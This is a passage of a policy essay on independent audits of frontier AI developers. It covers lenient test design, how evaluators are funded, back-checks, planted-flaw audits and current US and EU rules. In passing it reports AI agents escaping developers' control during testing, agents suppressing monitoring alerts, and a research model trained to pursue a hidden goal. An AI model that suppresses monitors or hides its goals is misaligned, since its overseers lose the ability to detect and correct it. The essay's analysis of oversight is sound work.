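But the experiment is also the best evidence that audits don't have to turn into the rituals Power describes. Factories under the new system had the same regulator, the same limits and many of the same audit firms as those under the old one, yet they polluted less. An experiment in Indonesia by the economist Benjamin Olken (2007) had a similar result. When officials told villages that the government would definitely audit their road projects, instead of auditing about 4% of them, the share of spending that went missing fell by around eight percentage points.

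Power's criticism remains strong where it is hard to measure what matters. Engineers can sample a river or dig up a road to check its gravel, but nobody can do the equivalent for a model's alignment. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research saying it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the test settings. An evaluator could still check many simpler claims, such as whether the company's monitors covered every agent it ran last month. She should keep those results separate from her opinion about alignment, so that readers don't mistake confidence in the results for confidence in the opinion.

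### How an honest test can mislead

A company that chooses the test can mislead people even if the auditor reports the result perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out the theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted by choosing what to investigate, without hiding or faking any result.

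The same arithmetic works for a model release. Suppose a new model is safe with probability 0.6, and the board will release it only if it is at least 80% sure that it is safe. Without a test, the board never releases. The company now chooses a test that every safe model passes, along with 37.5% of unsafe ones. The chance of a pass is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75,

and the chance that a model that passed is safe is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. That is just enough for the board. It releases the model in 75% of cases, and one release in five is unsafe. A test that revealed everything would lead to a release in 60% of cases, all of them safe.

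The company has chosen the most lenient test that would still convince the board. If 40% of unsafe models passed, the board would be only 79% sure after a pass that the model was safe, and would refuse. The evaluator has reported every result correctly.

The test gives the board no expected benefit. A board that must be 80% sure a model is safe before releasing it is treating an unsafe release as four times as bad as a safe release is good. If a safe release is worth 1, the board's expected gain with this test is 0.6 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0, the same as if it never released anything. With the fully revealing test, the expected gain would be 0.6. People outside the company, who might suffer much more from an unsafe model, would be worse off than with no test.

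A company could design such a test without intending to mislead anyone. It might give the evaluator four days, when the worst failures appear only in tasks that run for weeks, or limit her to one stage of training because the other stages contain trade secrets. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if major risks are outside the scope, customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she gains from stricter standards, but she has a point, because a four-day test can't complete a task that runs for weeks.

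A tougher board would help. If it insisted on being 95% sure that a model was safe before releasing it, the company would have to choose a test that passed only about 8% of unsafe models. The board would then release 63% of models, and one in 20 of those released would be unsafe. But this works only if the board knows how lenient the test is. If the company used a test that every model passes and the board thought the test was perfect, the board would release every model, and two in five would be unsafe.

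The evaluator should therefore report that the model passed her test and estimate how many unsafe models would also have passed. She could also add a test that the company didn't choose. If this second test caught half of the unsafe models that passed the first, without failing any safe ones, the board would release in 67.5% of cases and one release in nine would be unsafe.

### Paying for AI evaluators

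AI evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the results, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules prevent the crudest kind of pressure, but the developer still decides whether to offer another contract, and that decision can depend on the last report.

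METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. Donors can cause bias too, since a foundation that worries about AI might prefer to fund people who find alarming things, but this bias would be the opposite of the one a developer's fee could cause.

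According to NPR, METR has disclosed that getting free computing and access to unreleased models from developers gives it an incentive to keep the relationship "cordial". It also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with them. A fund could remove one favour by buying the computing at the normal price, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

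An auditor's other business with the client is probably the hardest conflict of interest to manage, because it can be worth far more than the evaluation. Suppose a consultancy earns $5 million from evaluating a developer and $100 million from selling the developer's products. Even if nobody mentioned the larger sum to the evaluators, they would know that their employer hoped to keep it. Using a separate team for evaluations wouldn't solve this if both teams had the same boss.

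The main options, and the problems that would remain, are roughly these:

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, by a fee | The developer | A harsh report may cost the evaluator the next contract |
| Donors, with free computing from the developer | The developer, by granting access | The developer can stop inviting the evaluator |
| A pool that developers pay into | The developer | It can still shop around for a lenient evaluator |
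| A pool that developers pay into | A third party | Nobody knows whether the evaluator did good work |
| A pool, with back-checks and pay for accuracy | A third party | It needs many qualified people and more access to secrets |

Only the last row resembles the Gujarat experiment. A common pool, one of Anthropic's long-term suggestions, would by itself still let each developer pick its favourite evaluator. It would be better for developers to pay a fixed price and have no choice of evaluator, as Gujarat's factories now do with their auditors. The third party would also need to be independent of the developers. If they appointed its managers and could stop paying whenever they liked, the conflict of interest would move to the third party.

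A developer may fairly want to reject an evaluator who is about to join a rival. The third party could let the developer reject one evaluator per audit, with written reasons, and then assign a replacement. The developer could then avoid an obvious risk, but it could not keep rejecting evaluators until it got a lenient one.

### Checking the checkers

Developers could adopt back-checks before anyone has agreed on a pool. Suppose one team reads 10,000 transcripts of a model's work and reports that the model was deceptive in 2% of them. A second team could classify a random 500 of the 10,000 without seeing the first team's answers. If the first team's figure is right, the second should find about ten deceptive transcripts. If it found 30, the two teams would have to review their disagreements together, and they might discover that the first team had been lenient or that the definition of deception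 was vague.

The second team should have little to gain from pleasing the developer. Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges that were licensed to audit only a different class of factories, so they could never win these factories as clients. Universities or government institutes could provide the second team for AI. They would see only a sample of the material and could read it on the developer's premises. Their pay should depend on accuracy, not on how many faults they find, because rewarding faults would produce false alarms.

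In Gujarat, both groups of factories knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment properly for the day. A developer could likewise give an evaluator a more carefully prepared version of a model than customers get. To check for this, a back-checker could buy an ordinary account after the release and repeat a sample of the tests, without needing the developer's permission. This would work for the safeguards on the public product, but not for tests that require a version without safeguards.

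Another method is to plant a flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Anthropic did something similar for research in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only question the model, without access to its internals or training data. A planted flaw can therefore test the access an evaluator is given as well as the evaluator, but it can't show that the evaluator would find a kind of flaw nobody has thought of.

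### Too few people to be choosy

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working on these factories in the experiment's first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, NPR reports, and they have different specialties. If only three groups can properly test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one of them has a contract with the developer, random assignment can only choose between the other two.

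METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But training someone to read a developer's training records and notice what is missing takes much longer than raising money.

People qualified to audit AI developers have often worked for one or have friends who do. Robin Bloomfield, who has experience in nuclear safety and evaluated AI for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave very few evaluators, and some of them wouldn't know what to look for.

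In a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong, an unconnected beginner might notice 20% of serious flaws and report them all. An expert who used to work for the developer might notice 80%, talk herself out of reporting a quarter of those, and so report 60% of the total. The expert is much more useful despite her bias. If back-checks led her to report 95% of what she noticed, she would report 76% of the total. Independence can't replace skill, but it is still worth having, partly because readers can't easily tell how biased a particular expert is.

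An audit team could therefore have former employees examine the evidence and have someone with no ties to the company write the conclusions. Anyone who still owns shares in the company should stay off the team, since selling shares is easier than giving up what one knows about the company. The team could also publish any disagreement between the former employees and the person who wrote the conclusions.

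The shortage also affects how long an assignment should last. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as it certainly does at an AI company. But the factory audits suggest that auditors who return to the same client find less. A fixed term of perhaps two years, which the developer can't end early or renew, would give an evaluator time to learn the systems and no reason to please anyone to keep the job.

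## What changes when the law imposes the check?

A developer that lets someone else choose its evaluator takes a risk that its rivals can avoid. A company can therefore sincerely want a check that it would never adopt by itself. Suppose a thorough audit costs a company 10 and earns it 15 in public trust, but it loses another 20 in business if it is the only one to slow down for an audit. It loses 15 overall if it accepts the audit alone, but gains 5 if the law makes every rival accept one too.

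Few of the rules that governments had adopted by December 2026 went this far. Some were promises that a company could drop at will. In the strictest models, which come from outside AI, a company can't refuse inspectors.

### Promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" will each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee will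 receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

A company that did all this well would be much easier to trust, but the company picks the auditor, who reports to its board. The Accord doesn't establish a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai adds that the Accord doesn't define who may do the assessment or what independence requires. A developer could therefore hire a firm to audit controls that the firm had helped design.

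The Accord also sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

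In October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton said that at its first meeting the task force had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure companies implement the Accord. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI.

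Companies kept their earlier promises to the White House unevenly, as far as outsiders could tell. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, including testing by outsiders and protecting their models' weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

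These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they may understate what companies did. A company that protects its weights well has a reason not to describe how, and Meta, one of the 11, was giving away the weights of its main models anyway. A high score doesn't prove that the promises worked either, since OpenAI might have hired outside testers without them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and unmonitored. They suggest that, six months after making such promises, companies publish a report on what they did about each one. The Accord's wording is hardly more precise, so Clayton's task force would have to do the monitoring.

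### Tests by invitation

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their salaries. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before and after release. But the company decides whether to give the testers access, and it can still release a model that did badly in the tests.

An order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026, he signed a new order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both called it an important step. Their support committed them to little,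 because they could still decline a review they expected to go badly.

### Laws that require publication

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks, but the law doesn't require them to use any. The state also receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, as well as reports of serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier draft required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

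New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but both can help an auditor who is already working there. The auditor can compare the company's published framework with what the company does, and a false statement breaks the law.

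Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been optional, but certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That defence is a strong incentive but a risky one, since people harmed by a badly certified model could lose their chance of compensation. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a developer's customers find out who did an audit, but the developer could still choose the most lenient auditor listed.

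### Laws that require an outsider

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign the Code commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models too. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it obeys the Act.

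The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when a new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable, given how few evaluators there are. But the developer, which has an interest in the outcome, is the first to judge whether the new model is similar enough and whether any applicant was qualified.

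European regulators have more power than the evaluators. Developers send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including any outside evaluations. The Commission can also appoint its own experts, demand access to a model or its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with the maximum of $1 million that California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

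Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028. At the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, each audit would cover several models at once and would come long after customers had started using most of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains its three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual independent audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification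 organization" for ongoing assessment.

The verifier would see unredacted material and judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Each violation of the act's reporting duties could cost up to $1 million a day. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be about 7% of each day's revenue. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend a model, even one that only its own staff use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

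Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, and a licence alone didn't keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model of regulation, points out that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. But serious failures may be too rare to show which verifiers are bad. Suppose a lenient verifier's clients each have a 2% chance of a catastrophe in a year, and a strict one's clients have 1%. With five clients each, the lenient verifier would go ten years on average before its first catastrophe and the strict one twenty, so revoking the licence then would be far too late. To identify bad verifiers sooner, the government would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, which takes skilled staff, so the bill's neglect of the office that would run the system is a serious weakness.

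An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, addressed part of this problem. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), verifiers would have audited developers twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked, and sent the director their reports. A regulator that receives every report can at least notice when a verifier never reports a problem.

| Arrangement | Who picks the outsider | What the outsider sees | Who gets the report | What can follow a bad one |
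|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | A committee of the developer's board | No legal penalty |
| CAISI tests | The government, if the developer invites it | Models covered by the agreement | The government and the developer | The developer decides |
| SB 53 | Nobody has to | Nothing guaranteed | The public reads the developer's own account | Up to $1 million if the developer broke the law |
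| EU Act and Code | The developer, though the Commission can send its own experts | Enough to test for serious risks, and source code if the Commission demands it | The AI Office | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Unredacted material | CAISI's director, under the earlier draft | Daily fines for violations, or an emergency order |

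The bill's future is uncertain. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she hasn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

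Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but with 56 of 100 senators they fall short of the 60 votes most bills need, and they couldn't override a veto alone. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, and Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, told a panel on 1 December that they didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year.

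A top OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI may sincerely want a check that binds every developer. But a developer could also prefer a federal law because it replaces tougher state laws, so OpenAI's reaction to Trahan's new version will be a better test of its motives.

### California's suit against OpenAI

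Without waiting for an audit law, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it threatens a considerable number of people, and that the company broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court had yet ruled on the claims.

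Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, so the order matters far more. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

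The fraud claim could give voluntary promises some legal force. Bonta argues that OpenAI's statements about safety deceived the public. If he wins on that point, a company that claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it might face a similar suit. Companies could respond by promising less, but SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

The suit also shows how candour can hurt a company. It relies partly on OpenAI's own reports of incidents, including its disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents. To prevent that, a law could penalise hiding an incident much more heavily than having one, and reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly.

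### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. The commission chooses and employs these resident inspectors, and it recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry. Its rules require plants to give the inspectors a free office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

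An inspector at a nuclear plant has something close to the employee-like access that Altman promised, except that the plant can't narrow it. If she wonders about a faulty pump, she can read the maintenance log and question the mechanic without asking whether the mechanic is on an approved list. She can't shut down the reactor herself, but she reports to an agency that can.

The commission moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most, and doesn't let them own shares in the plants' owners, to keep them from growing too close to a plant's staff. AI developers change their systems much faster than nuclear plants do, so moving an AI developer's inspectors sooner would waste less knowledge that is still useful.

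Rotation doesn't protect the officials higher up. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the decision, even though the agency had no stake in the plant. The resident inspectors had also missed the damage as it grew over several years, so access to the plant didn't guarantee that anyone would recognise the problem.

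It is hard to measure how much resident inspectors improve safety. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from several per reactor a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry also improved its training and created its own body to inspect plants, so the drop can't be attributed to the resident inspectors alone.

Better evidence comes from California's workplace-safety agency, which randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. A 2012 paper in Science by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared these workplaces with similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. It reported that injuries fell by 9.4% after inspections and their cost by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors could fine employers for what they found, and they looked for familiar dangers such as unguarded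 machines, which are far easier to recognise than a misaligned model.

### Monitors after a scandal

A judge or prosecutor can make a company that broke the law accept an outside monitor, usually for a few years. In a typical settlement, the company proposes candidates, the Justice Department picks one, and the company pays. The monitor reports to the department as well as the company. If the company doesn't cooperate, prosecutors can revive the charges, which gives a monitor more leverage than an invited evaluator. After Apple lost a case over e-book prices in 2013, the courts refused to let it suspend its monitor's work. Apple had objected to, among other things, his demands for interviews with its leaders.

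Monitors don't always change a company, even when a judge supervises it. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, was on criminal probation with a monitor from 2017 to 2022 after a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people. The judge counted at least 31 wildfires that the company started during its probation, which killed 113 people, and admitted that the effort to reform it had failed. The monitor's team found dangerous trees near power lines that the company's own inspectors had missed, so the fires might have been worse without it. But the team could inspect only a sample of a huge network that the company had neglected for decades.

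There is little systematic evidence. In 2009, Congress's audit office found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether settlements of this kind reduced corporate crime. The public often can't judge either. HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after Mexican drug traffickers had laundered money through it, and in 2017 an appeals court kept his report secret. A court that appointed a monitor for OpenAI could avoid this by deciding at the start which parts of the reports to publish.

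### The case against mandates

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the December panel that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. This objection is serious because a law that required today's tests might keep companies running them after better ones existed. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that the FRONTIER Act avoids writing technical standards into law. Verifiers would use the best methods at the time to judge whether a framework is adequate. But a vague standard gives a lenient verifier more discretion and makes it harder for a regulator to prove that the verifier did bad work.

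The history of accounting also suggests that a law can require audits before the methods are mature. In 1933 and 1934, the United States began to require audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, but the profession issued its first formal accounting standards only in 1939. The demand for audits gave accountants a reason to agree on rules. Early audits were no doubt uneven, and early AI audits would be too, so a law could first require auditors to check factual claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported, and later require opinions about a model's safety.

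Critics also worry that companies will treat a legal duty as paperwork. This can happen, but it happens without a law too, and the bill's verifiers would have to judge both whether the paperwork exists and whether the safeguards work. Unannounced inspections, like those the nuclear commission carries out, would be a more practical fix, because a company can't prepare its files for a visit it doesn't expect.

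Developers may worry most about delay. If an evaluation takes 20 working days and a rival releases a model in the meantime, the company that waited could lose customers for good. But the laws and bills described here don't let an auditor veto a release. The European Code comes closest, since it puts the outside evaluation before the release, but the developer still makes the decision. A compulsory wait would also hurt each company less than a voluntary one if its rivals came under the same law, because they would have to wait too. A Chinese developer that sold only in China would not be covered, and American companies will surely keep raising this point. Their objection is stronger against a long wait for every model than against a few weeks for the most capable ones.
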